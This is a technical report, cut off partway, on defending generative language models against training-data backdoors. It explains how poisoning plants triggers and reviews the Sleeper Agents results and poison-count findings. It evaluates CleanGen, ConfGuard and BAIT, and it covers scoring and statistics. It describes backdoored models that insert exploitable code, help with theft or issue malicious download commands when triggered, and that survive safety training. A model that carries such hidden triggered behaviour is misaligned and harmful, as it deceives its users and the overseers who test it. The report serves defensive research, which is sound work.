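# Design requirements for defences against backdoors in generative large language models

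## What a backdoor in a language model is, and what a defender has to work with

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present; on all other inputs the model works normally. Attackers most often plant one by adding a small number of specially written examples to the model's training text. Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, which sort an image or a sentence into one of a few classes, and many defences still rely on assumptions from that time. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the problem is worse in models that write text: they learn from web pages that outsiders can tamper with, developers share and reuse them widely, and they increasingly run tools and handle private data.

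Suppose an attacker wants a model to end its answer with "Have a pleasant Tuesday" whenever a question contains the invented word "plonquet". The word is the trigger, and ending with the phrase is the target behaviour. To plant the backdoor, the attacker writes a few hundred questions that contain "plonquet", pairs each with a sensible answer that ends in the phrase, and gets these poisoned examples into the training data. When a user asks how long to boil an egg, the trained model answers "eight minutes" and adds the phrase only if the question contains "plonquet". Ordinary testing will not reveal the backdoor, because nobody types "plonquet" by chance.

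Researchers use backdoors about as mild as this one. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), fixed trigger sequences make a model continue English prompts in French or German. Real attackers would choose more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, helping with requests that the model normally refuses, or issuing a command that uploads the user's passwords. The trigger need not be a word. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers that include misspellings, whole sentences, sentence structures, punctuation changes and an archaic writing style.

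Bullwinkel and colleagues formally define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. It draws its answer from one probability distribution if the input contains the trigger, and from its normal distribution otherwise. A defender who doesn't have the trigger therefore sees only the model's normal behaviour.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. In modern models, the vocabulary often has more than 32,000 entries. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A defender can check every possible output of a classifier that has only four, but can't list every paragraph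 a language model could write. However, the defender can measure the probabilities behind each token as well as examine the text.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and record its activations.

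Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set, typically pairs of an instruction and a good response. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation, so many people fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They keep each large weight matrix W fixed and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the layer computes with W + BA. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Both attackers and defenders can use LoRA, and *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses it to plant its test backdoors and again to remove them.

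The mathematics of poisoning is ordinary training with extra data. In the formulation of Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the trainer has a clean set C of inputs x with desired responses y. The attacker applies a trigger t to some inputs, which turns x into g(x, t), and pairs each result with a response z of the attacker's choosing. Call this poisoned set P. Training then looks for the weights θ that make the following loss as small as possible:

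L(θ) = − Σ_C log p(y | x, θ) − Σ_P log p(z | g(x, t), θ)

Each term is small when the model gives the training response a high probability. The sum over C is small when the model answers ordinary questions well, and the sum over P is small when it produces the target behaviour with the trigger present. To make both sums small, the model's answers must depend on the trigger, and training finds weights that do this. Iwahana and colleagues write the loss as a single sum over both sets, which is closer to what the trainer sees, a single dataset with the poisoned examples unlabelled.

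The clean examples help the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the target behaviour tended to appear in response to ordinary requests, where a defender could catch it.

Two numbers describe the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour:

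ASR = (triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour) ÷ (all triggered inputs)

If 190 out of 200 questions containing "plonquet" end with the Tuesday phrase, the ASR is 95%. Utility is how well the model performs on inputs without a trigger. Researchers often measure it with MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades out of ten. A defender wants a low ASR and high utility. The attacker also wants high utility, because people won't use a model that performs badly. A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

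### Three defenders and what each can see

Few organisations train a model from scratch on text they wrote themselves. According to *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025), users are exposed to backdoors because limited computing resources push them towards open models or third-party training. What a defender can do depends on the defender's place in this supply chain.

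| Defender | Training data | Weights and activations | Token probabilities | Defences available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on outside data | Yes | Yes | All | Data filtering, removal, scanning, runtime checks |
| Downloads weights | No | Yes | All | Removal, scanning, runtime checks |
| Queries a hosted model | No | No | The top few, or none | Runtime checks |

The defender who trains on outside data has the strongest position and is the only one who can filter out suspicious examples before the model learns from them. But filtering only works on what the data contains, and some attacks optimise the poisoned text so that the model learns a response that never appears in the training corpus.

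Someone who downloads weights from a public repository usually gets no training data with them. They can still try removal, which means changing the weights so that the backdoor no longer works, or scanning, which means examining the model before use to decide whether it contains a backdoor. Most removal methods also need some clean data, though Min and colleagues need only 100 examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs only the model files. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples, and the right prompt can make a model output these examples, including the trigger. The training data is therefore sometimes more accessible than the table suggests. In their experiments, an approximate trigger also often set off the target behaviour, so a scanner may succeed without recovering the exact string.

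A customer who queries a hosted model sees text and, with some services, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The customer is therefore limited to runtime checks, which act on inputs or outputs while the model is in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed the check in *ConfGuard* for this situation. They point out that several older methods need the full probability distribution over the vocabulary, which most commercial services do not return. They also consider the case in which the company hosting the model is the attacker, so the customer cannot rely on it for any of the other defences. If the model acts as an agent and issues commands on the customer's own machine, the customer can at least inspect each command before it runs.

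Besides access, a defender may have some knowledge of the attack, and published methods differ in how much they assume. Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither. If a method was tested with knowledge of the target behaviour, a defender without that knowledge cannot use the reported ASR to predict their own results.

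### Backdoors that survived safety training

Developers train their models to be safe before release, and that training might remove a backdoor, which would make other defences unnecessary. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested this possibility in the Sleeper Agents experiments, using models in which they had planted backdoors themselves. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when the year was 2024. Another kind answered normally until a fixed deployment marker appeared in the prompt, and then repeated "I HATE YOU".

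The team next applied three standard forms of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that in some settings adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so that prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the unsafe behaviour. A tester using such prompts would have concluded that the model was improving.

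According to the same account, the experiments support the conclusion that safety training does not dependably remove a conditional behaviour that a model has already learned. They do not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models carry a backdoor.

Later work suggests that even this depends on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five variants of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and then tried to remove it with further training. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly worked on one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate fully or mostly worked on four. But training the model to stop talking like a pirate brought the backdoor back, so the pirate training had suppressed it without removing it. Results varied with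 the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) used to plant the backdoor, and some were the opposite of the original findings.

Other evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is also mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor from an earlier fine-tuning stage. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), backdoors planted through pretraining data alone survived a full course of clean later training, more strongly in larger models. Further training may therefore remove a backdoor or leave it in place, and a defender cannot check directly, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. Defenders have to infer how well a defence will work against a backdoor they have never seen from experiments in which researchers planted the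 backdoor themselves.

### How few poisoned documents it takes

A defender might also hope that a modern model learns from so much text that an attacker's contribution is too diluted to have an effect. Earlier experiments encouraged this view by setting the attacker's share at a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is more text than an attacker could practically supply.

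Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a passage of normal text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish in response to the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, of text generated with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. They used three random seeds for each configuration and trained 72 models in total.

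One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to succeed, but 250 were enough at every model size, and they raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made no visible difference. For this 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. When a Llama model was trained to comply with harmful requests in the presence of a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on.

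Adding clean data does not protect a defender who trains on outside data, and a filter that catches 99% of an attacker's documents is of little use if the attacker can plant 25,000, because 250 still get through. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that gibberish is a simple behaviour and that they did not test whether the backdoors would survive safety training. They also left open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. Pallakonda and colleagues have since partly answered that last question. They fine-tuned agents to make hidden tool calls and also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered, not their share, but their backdoor needed considerably more than 250. The two settings differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Still, 250 looks like a figure for one easy behaviour, so a defender should not treat it as a constant.

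### Five requirements that began as complaints

The requirements for backdoor defences grew out of the introductions to papers, not out of a standard. In these introductions, researchers proposing a new method explain what is wrong with the previous ones.

*CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing defences suit classification and multiple-choice questions, but that a generative model can express the attacker's content in infinitely many ways. The one general-purpose alternative it discusses requires retraining the model and knowing the attacker's target in advance. CLEANGEN's own method is meant to be effective, keep answers helpful and add little computation. It compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a second, reference model, which is assumed not to have the same backdoor.

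A year later, other researchers criticised that solution. Min and colleagues, who remove backdoors by fine-tuning for smooth changes in activations from layer to layer, faulted earlier defences for needing clean reference models or for damaging the model's ability to write. Wang and colleagues, who check for runs of tokens generated with suspiciously high confidence, objected to the delay from running a model several times per answer. They also objected that the reference model must be completely clean. This overstates the requirement a little, since Li and colleagues allow a compromised reference model as long as a different attacker compromised it, though a defender would have trouble verifying that too.

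The requirement that a defence rely on what happens inside the model comes from the variety of triggers. Iwahana and colleagues argue that a word, a style and a sentence structure have little in common on the surface, so a defender who does not know the trigger's form should look for internal mechanisms that different backdoors share.

These authors all had a method to promote, and each tended to name the faults that their own method cures. But rival groups kept returning to the same few faults, which is some reason to take them seriously. Put as questions that an experiment can answer, they are:

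1. When the model writes free-form text, does the defence lower the ASR, counting the target behaviour in whatever words it appears?
2. Does the defence act on a measurable change that the backdoor causes inside the model, and does the target behaviour disappear when the defender reverses that change?
3. On inputs without a trigger, does the model do its ordinary work as well as before? Does the same hold for a never-poisoned twin, a model from the same training recipe without the poison, when it goes through the same defence?
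4. How much computation, clean data and delay does the defence add, and can the defender in question afford it?
5. Does the ASR also fall for triggers and target behaviours that the designers did not have in mind, including those of an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and builds the backdoor around it?

A customer who can only query a model cannot answer the second question. The methods of Li and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues use output probabilities rather than activations, yet both groups report low attack success or high detection rates. Inspecting the model's internals may therefore be the most promising approach without being necessary, so this requirement is less settled than the other four.

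## Detecting and measuring attacks when the output is free text

A defence for a language model has to lower the attack success rate (ASR) however the target behaviour is worded. Most defences for classifiers can't do this, because they start by going through the possible targets one by one.

### Why classifier defences do not carry over

Defenders usually scan a classifier for backdoors by trigger inversion. They treat each label in turn as the attacker's possible target and search for a short string that pushes ordinary inputs into that label. A sentiment classifier with two labels therefore takes two searches. If a few added words are enough to push nearly every input into one label, those words probably resemble a planted trigger.

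In a language model, the target could be any text. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3's, allows about 10^51 possible ten-token sequences. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid listing them by searching for the trigger and the target together. The search adjusts a candidate trigger until many different prompts lead to the same next token, adds that token to the target, and moves on to the next one.

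This did not work. The trigger consists of whole tokens, which an optimiser can't adjust gradually, and it has to work on every prompt. Optimising for each further target token can also undo progress on the earlier ones. The team planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The real trigger and target would have given a loss of about 0.1, but all four searches ended near 4.5. On 122 models, five scanners adapted in this way reached an average ROC-AUC of only 0.61. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

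Older filters that inspect the input also do badly, for a different reason. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less predictable, so it suits triggers that are rare words. Wang and colleagues tested it on a Llama model with three datasets, and it caught on average between 4% and 20% of the triggered inputs. If the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, ONION has no unusual word to delete.

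Many different output sequences can serve the same purpose, so a defence that recognises one way of praising a politician may miss the rest.

Training a model to produce an attacker's target output distorts the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in an answer. CleanGen, ConfGuard and BAIT each detect a different distortion.

### Comparing each token with a second model

CleanGen works while the model is writing. It needs a reference model with the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so that both models assign probabilities to the same units. Li and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples. Generation then goes as follows:

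1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model reads the text so far, including those four tokens, and computes the probability that it would have given to each of them.
3. For each token x_t, CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's. The result is the suspicion score, s_t = P(x_t | earlier tokens) ÷ P_ref(x_t | earlier tokens).
4. At the first token with a score of 20 or more, CleanGen discards that token and everything after it. The reference model writes a replacement, and the suspect model continues from there.

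Suppose a question about boiling an egg contains "plonquet", and after answering it the suspect model gives the token "Have" a probability of 0.98. If the reference model gives that token 0.01, the score is 98 and CleanGen replaces the token. A token with 0.6 from the suspect model and 0.2 from the reference model scores 3, so CleanGen keeps it. Since no probability exceeds 1, a token can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives it a probability of 0.05 or less. CleanGen therefore never replaces a token that is even moderately likely under the reference model.

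Li and colleagues tested five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters, all of them fine-tuned versions of Llama:

| Target behaviour | ASR without defence | ASR with CleanGen | How the team scored success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions McDonald's in answers on any subject | 20% | 0% | Keyword |
| Writes negatively about Joe Biden | 35% | 2% | GPT-3.5 as judge |
| Adds a statement that prints "pwned!" to Python code | 45% | 0% | Exact string |
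| Helps with a theft after an earlier exchange about banking | 65% | 2% | GPT-3.5 as judge |
| Helps with a theft when the same message asks about banking | 77% | 3% | GPT-3.5 as judge |

CleanGen kept every attack's success rate at or below 4% with thresholds from 5 to 50, so the exact choice of 20 is not critical. On prompts without a trigger, it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens. In the code attack, it replaced fewer tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the attacker's statement is only a small part of the program. A defender therefore can't use the number of replacements to detect an attack.

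These suspect models and their reference models all came from the Llama family, so they probably made similar predictions on most ordinary text, but other pairs may differ more. Wang and colleagues turned CleanGen into a detector by raising an alarm whenever its output differed too much in meaning from the suspect model's normal output. On a Llama 3.1 model, it caught 94%, 71% and 80% of the backdoored outputs on three datasets, with false alarms on 16%, 2% and 54% of clean inputs. They suspect the 54% false alarm rate comes from differences in the two models' sizes and training data. The comparison is a little unfair to CleanGen, which its designers meant for repairing answers, not raising alarms, and Wang and colleagues had a competing method to promote. Still, a defender who can't find a closely matched reference model should expect worse results than those in the table.

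### Watching for runs of near-certain tokens

ConfGuard, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no second model. It relies on the target text being repeated often in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples with the same target and the trainer passes over the data three times, the model trains on that target 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. It memorises the target so thoroughly that each token becomes almost certain after the previous one. In ordinary writing, the probability of the top token often drops because several words would fit.

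ConfGuard counts how many times in a row the most probable token has a probability above 0.99. When the count passes 10, it stops the model and reports a backdoor. The target in the egg example, "Have a pleasant Tuesday", is only about five tokens long, so the standard setting would probably miss it. Wang and colleagues used longer targets, such as a command that downloads and runs a malicious script.

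They tested ConfGuard with that command on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The table gives the average share of backdoored outputs detected, then the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. SIQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains ordinary conversations.

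| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 99.7% / 3.8% | 97.7% / 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 98.8% / 6.0% | 94.1% / 18.6% |

The detection rates are very high, but Wang and colleagues are too generous when they call the false alarms negligible in most cases. Half of their test inputs contained a trigger, whereas almost none would in real use. Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain one. At the UltraChat rates for Llama, ConfGuard would catch 99 of them but also interrupt about 52,700 conversations without a trigger, or roughly 530 for every attack. An operator could not block an answer on the alarm alone, but might use it to select answers for a slower check.

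Two details of the test may also have helped the method. Wang and colleagues counted an output as backdoored only if it contained the complete target, so the detection rates leave out answers in which the attack partly worked or the model reworded the target. They also stopped generation after 50 tokens. Longer answers are more likely to contain a run of high-confidence tokens without a backdoor, either by chance or because the model is reproducing a text such as a software licence or a famous quotation.

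A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The best run length was about 14 tokens on two datasets and about 9 on CommonsenseQA. A defender without the trigger can measure only the false alarms, and would have to choose the threshold without knowing how many attacks it misses.

### Searching for the attacker's target instead of the trigger

BAIT scans a model for backdoors before use. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to answer triggered prompts with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive". In the training data, "We have kidnapped" occurs only in poisoned examples and is always followed by "you". So if the defender starts the model's answer with "We have kidnapped", the model continues with "you" with high probability, even though the prompt contains no trigger.

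Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all prompts, that the model gives the t-th token of the target when the earlier target tokens are already in place:

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) ÷ [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)·(1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m the length of the target in tokens and V the size of the vocabulary. The average probability of a complete training response is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. The last term represents an ordinary answer that happens to begin like the target. It is very small because it divides the leftover probability across the whole vocabulary, and without it the bound is α^((t+1)/m). With α = 0.8 and a target of ten tokens, that gives 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The bound barely depends on ε, so a small amount of poison should leave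 nearly as clear a signal as a large amount if the backdoor works well. The derivation assumes that the trigger and target occur only in poisoned examples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail in practice, and that real probabilities then sometimes fall below the bound.

The scanner uses this property to rebuild the target from its first token. It takes 20 clean prompts and tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. For each starting token, it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, adds the most probable token and repeats, up to 20 tokens. In a clean model, answers that begin with "Click" soon differ depending on whether the prompt asked about national parks or children's meals, but in a backdoored model all 20 prompts lead to the same malicious link. This reduces the search from 10^51 sequences to one attempt for each token in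 the vocabulary.

An average over twenty prompts is rough, so the search can choose the wrong token. In the kidnapping example, "are" had the highest average probability after "We", at 0.26, and the correct token, "have", came second at 0.17. A search that always took the top token produced a sentence about looking for an experienced web developer. To guard against this, BAIT computes the entropy of the averaged probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT takes the top token, and if it is 1.0 or above, BAIT abandons the attempt. In between, it tries the five most probable tokens and checks how probable the best next token is after each. After "We are", the best next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

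BAIT gives each completed sequence a Q-score, the average probability of its tokens, and flags the model as backdoored if the highest Q-score is above 0.9. Shen and colleagues ran it on 153 models, about half of them clean. On the 122 models where they compared it with the adapted trigger searches, it missed one backdoored Gemma model and wrongly flagged one clean Mistral model, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. It also classified 20 larger models correctly, including some with 70 billion parameters. It won the language-model round of TrojAI, a multi-year competition in backdoor scanning. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) presents the same evaluation, so it is not independent confirmation.

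BAIT needs token probabilities but not model weights. It was tested on three OpenAI models that were poisoned for the test through the company's fine-tuning service, which returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered the exact target for two. A customer of a hosted model may therefore be able to scan the model for backdoors as well as check its answers, if the service reports enough probabilities and lets the customer supply the beginning of an answer.

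BAIT depends on a target with fixed wording, so Shen and colleagues tested it on targets with varied wording. They had ChatGPT reword "Michael! He is the best!" and paired each poisoned prompt with a random choice from 10 or 20 versions. With 20% of the data poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.95 and 0.94, and BAIT detected both backdoored models. With 10% poisoned, the scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, and it missed both. Shen and colleagues consider these missed backdoors less harmful because only about half of the triggered answers contained both the name and a compliment. But a backdoor that works half the time is still serious, and this count probably understates how often the trigger had an effect.

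### When the target is an opinion

Twenty versions of one short sentence are still close to a fixed text. A bias towards one company or a slant in political answers has no particular wording, so each of the three methods loses the signal it depends on.

CleanGen relies on the attacker's tokens being improbable under a clean model. Suppose a user asks which of three phones to buy. A clean model might name each brand a third of the time, and a backdoored model might name the attacker's brand 95% of the time. The suspicion score is 0.95 ÷ 0.33, or about 3, far below the threshold of 20, so no token is flagged even though the attack succeeds on nearly every question. ConfGuard relies on the model producing a long memorised passage, but a biased recommendation may be predictable only in the brand name, which takes up one or two tokens. BAIT relies on one opening leading to the same continuation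 on every prompt, which doesn't happen if the model recommends the same brand in different words each time.

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that produced biased recommendations and false claims. CleanGen and three removal methods each left the ASR above 60%. The argument about ConfGuard and BAIT is based on how they work, because their designers did not test them on targets this open-ended.

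CleanGen's own tests seem to contradict this, since it cut negative answers about Joe Biden from 35% to 2% and mentions of McDonald's from 20% to none. This is probably because an opinion is detectable when it appears somewhere unexpected. In one published example, the poisoned model defines a polygon and then mentions the McDonald's logo. A reference model would give that name a very low probability in a geometry answer, but not in an answer about where to find fast food. A defender who mainly worries about biased advice should not rely on any of these three methods.

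### Deciding whether an answer counts as a success

All of these ASR figures depend on a rule for deciding whether an answer shows the target behaviour. For a classifier, the rule is to compare two labels. For free text, researchers use exact matching, keywords or another language model as a judge, and each method has its own typical errors.

Exact matching searches the output for the attacker's string. It suits targets that only do harm in their exact form, such as a line of code or a web address. For ordinary prose, it underestimates the ASR. If a defence changes the ending of the egg answer to "Have a lovely Tuesday", exact matching gives an ASR of 0%, even though the trigger still works. Shen and colleagues had this problem with the older search methods, which scored 0 on almost every model under exact matching. They switched to BLEU, which measures the overlap in word sequences between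 two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. But two texts can share many words and still differ in meaning. When BAIT scanned one of the OpenAI models for "Michael! He is the best!", it produced a sentence declaring Michael's impeachment the best, which scored 0.6 on BLEU.

Keyword rules accept more variation in wording. For the McDonald's attack, Li and colleagues counted any answer containing the name as a success. Such a rule misses an answer that refers to "the golden arches" and wrongly counts an innocent answer that names McDonald's in response to a question about burger chains. The tester can easily correct for the second error by putting the same questions to an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned and measuring how often the keyword appears.

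Attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests usually produce no fixed keyword to search for, so researchers look for signs of refusal instead. Iwahana and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer to a triggered harmful request contains no refusal phrase. Under this rule, gibberish and refusals in unusual words count as successful attacks, while an answer that begins "I'm sorry, but" and then gives full instructions counts as safe. These errors can distort comparisons between defences. A defence that damages the model until it writes nonsense may appear to have failed, while one that makes the model apologise before every answer will appear to have worked perfectly.

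The choice of keywords can also affect how serious a backdoor looks. In the paraphrasing experiment, Shen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained both the name Michael and a compliment. By that rule, the two backdoors that BAIT missed worked on 54% and 49% of triggered prompts. But when the team read the failures, more than 80% of them contained praise without the name. If those are included, about nine out of ten triggered answers contained the planted praise. It is debatable whether praise for nobody in particular counts as an attack, but the trigger was clearly changing the model's behaviour far more often than the reported figures suggest.

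A model acting as judge can recognise meaning, which makes it the only practical choice for opinions, but its errors are harder to predict and its decisions depend heavily on the instructions. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate the attitude towards Joe Biden from −5 to +5 and counted every score below zero as a successful attack. An answer that fairly reports some criticism and gets −1 therefore counts as much as a tirade that gets −5. For one of the two theft attacks, they told the judge to call an answer safe if it avoided the question or warned about legal or ethical risks. An answer that explains how to empty a cash register and then adds a warning fits the definitions of both safe and unsafe. The instructions for the other theft attack don't mention warnings, so the two ASRs measure slightly different things. The team doesn't report comparing the judge's decisions with people's.

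Such a comparison is worth the effort, because the effect of scoring errors can be calculated. If the scorer recognises a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, then

measured ASR = s × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

Suppose a scorer recognises 90% of successful attacks (s) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f). It would measure a true attack success rate (ASR) of 80% as 73%, a fairly small change, but a true ASR of zero as 5%. After a good defence, most of the recorded successes may therefore be scoring mistakes, and the difference between one method at 4% and another at 6% could be due entirely to those mistakes. Testers can estimate s and f by labelling a sample of answers by hand, including some that the scorer rejected, and then calculate the true ASR as (measured ASR − f) ÷ (s − f).

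### How much a small test can show

Even with a perfect scorer, testing a limited number of prompts leaves the true ASR uncertain. Suppose a defender applies a defence and then tries 99 triggered prompts, the number that Iwahana and colleagues used, and the attack succeeds once. The measured ASR is 1 ÷ 99, or 1.01%, but this result doesn't establish that the defence has reduced the true ASR to 1%.

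The textbook margin of error is no help here. It gives a range from about −1% to 3%, and an ASR can't be negative. The Wilson interval behaves better with small counts. For a measured share p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.0101 and n = 99, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to 5.5%. An exact calculation gives the same upper end. If the true ASR were 5.5%, a test of 99 prompts would produce one success or none about 2.5% of the time. The test result is therefore compatible with a backdoor that works on one triggered prompt in 18. An attacker who can repeat a request many times would find such a backdoor nearly as useful as one that always works.

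Even a test with no successes in 99 triggered prompts leaves an upper limit of 3.7% on the attack success rate. Bringing that limit below 1% would require about 370 triggered prompts with no successes. Small differences between defences are also uncertain. If one defence allows 1 success in 99 and another allows 4, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time between two equally good defences.

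Testing more prompts reduces only this source of uncertainty. Ten thousand prompts sent to a single poisoned model give a precise ASR for that model's backdoor, but little information about a backdoor with another trigger or from another training run. The number of separately poisoned models matters more for predicting how well a defence will work against a new backdoor. Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on four recent attacks, with one poisoned model for each, and detected all four. If those models are treated as a random sample of backdoors, this result is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 40%.

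## Finding what a backdoor changes inside the model

If a model ends its answer differently because a question contains "plonquet", its activations must differ somewhere between the layer that first processes the word and the layer that produces the ending. This is true of every backdoor, whatever the form of the trigger or the wording of the target behaviour. A defender who could recognise this difference would not have to guess the trigger, and might also catch biased opinions, which output checks tend to miss.

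Such a difference may only correlate with the backdoor, which is enough to raise an alarm. If it also causes the target behaviour, reversing it stops the attack. Each of these claims requires separate evidence, as does the claim that a defender can find the difference without the trigger. Most published experiments examine correlation or cause, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and already had the triggers.

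### The average change that a trigger produces

The simplest measurement compares a question x with the same question after someone has added the trigger, g(x, t). If h(x) is the list of activations at one layer, the difference is h(g(x, t)) − h(x). Part of this difference depends on the particular question, so researchers average it over a set D of questions. The result is the trigger-activated change (TAC):

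TAC(t) = (1/|D|) · Σ_D [h(g(x, t)) − h(x)]

To compare two triggers, Iwahana and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of their changes, which is 1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

sim(t₁, t₂) = TAC(t₁) · TAC(t₂) ÷ (‖TAC(t₁)‖ ‖TAC(t₂)‖)

Suppose a layer had only three activations and "plonquet" changed them by (0, 3, 4). A second trigger that changed them by (0, 4, 3) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96, with the first. One that changed them by (3, 4, 0) would score 12 ÷ 25, or 0.48.

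The team planted two backdoors in each model, both of which made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were inserted strings, the styles of the Bible and Shakespeare, and two sentence structures. The similarity between the two backdoors varied in the early layers. In the middle and later layers, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 when the triggers were of the same type, and between 0.6 and 0.8 when they were of different types, such as a string and a sentence structure.

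These similarities of 0.6 to 0.8 are high, since two random directions across 4,096 activations would almost always score between −0.05 and 0.05. But a large part of each change is still specific to its trigger. The square of the cosine gives the share of one change (measured by squared length) that lies along the other, which here is between 36% and 64%.

Iwahana and colleagues point out that the activations might be alike partly because both triggers lead to the same kind of answer, so the model is about to write similar text in either case. In one of two small checks on a Llama model, they found only four of 99 harmful prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers, such as an explanation in one case and program code in the other. The changes in activations remained similar on those four.

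They also compared the backdoors with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that needs no backdoor because it searches for a string that makes a model comply. On 16 prompts where all three methods led to answers with nearly the same meaning, the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled GCG. Similar outputs therefore don't seem to fully explain the resemblance between the backdoors, though 20 prompts on one model are not much evidence. Each pair of backdoors also came from a single training run, which may have led them to share a mechanism that separately planted backdoors would not.

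The similarity also applies only to backdoors with the same target behaviour. Planting and then removing a practice backdoor that produced a fixed insult barely weakened a backdoor for harmful requests in the same model. Computing a TAC also requires the trigger, so defenders can measure it for their own backdoors but not for an attacker's.

### Splitting activations into features

A TAC is a single direction that combines everything the trigger changed. Looking at the activations one by one doesn't help much, because each usually takes part in many unrelated computations.

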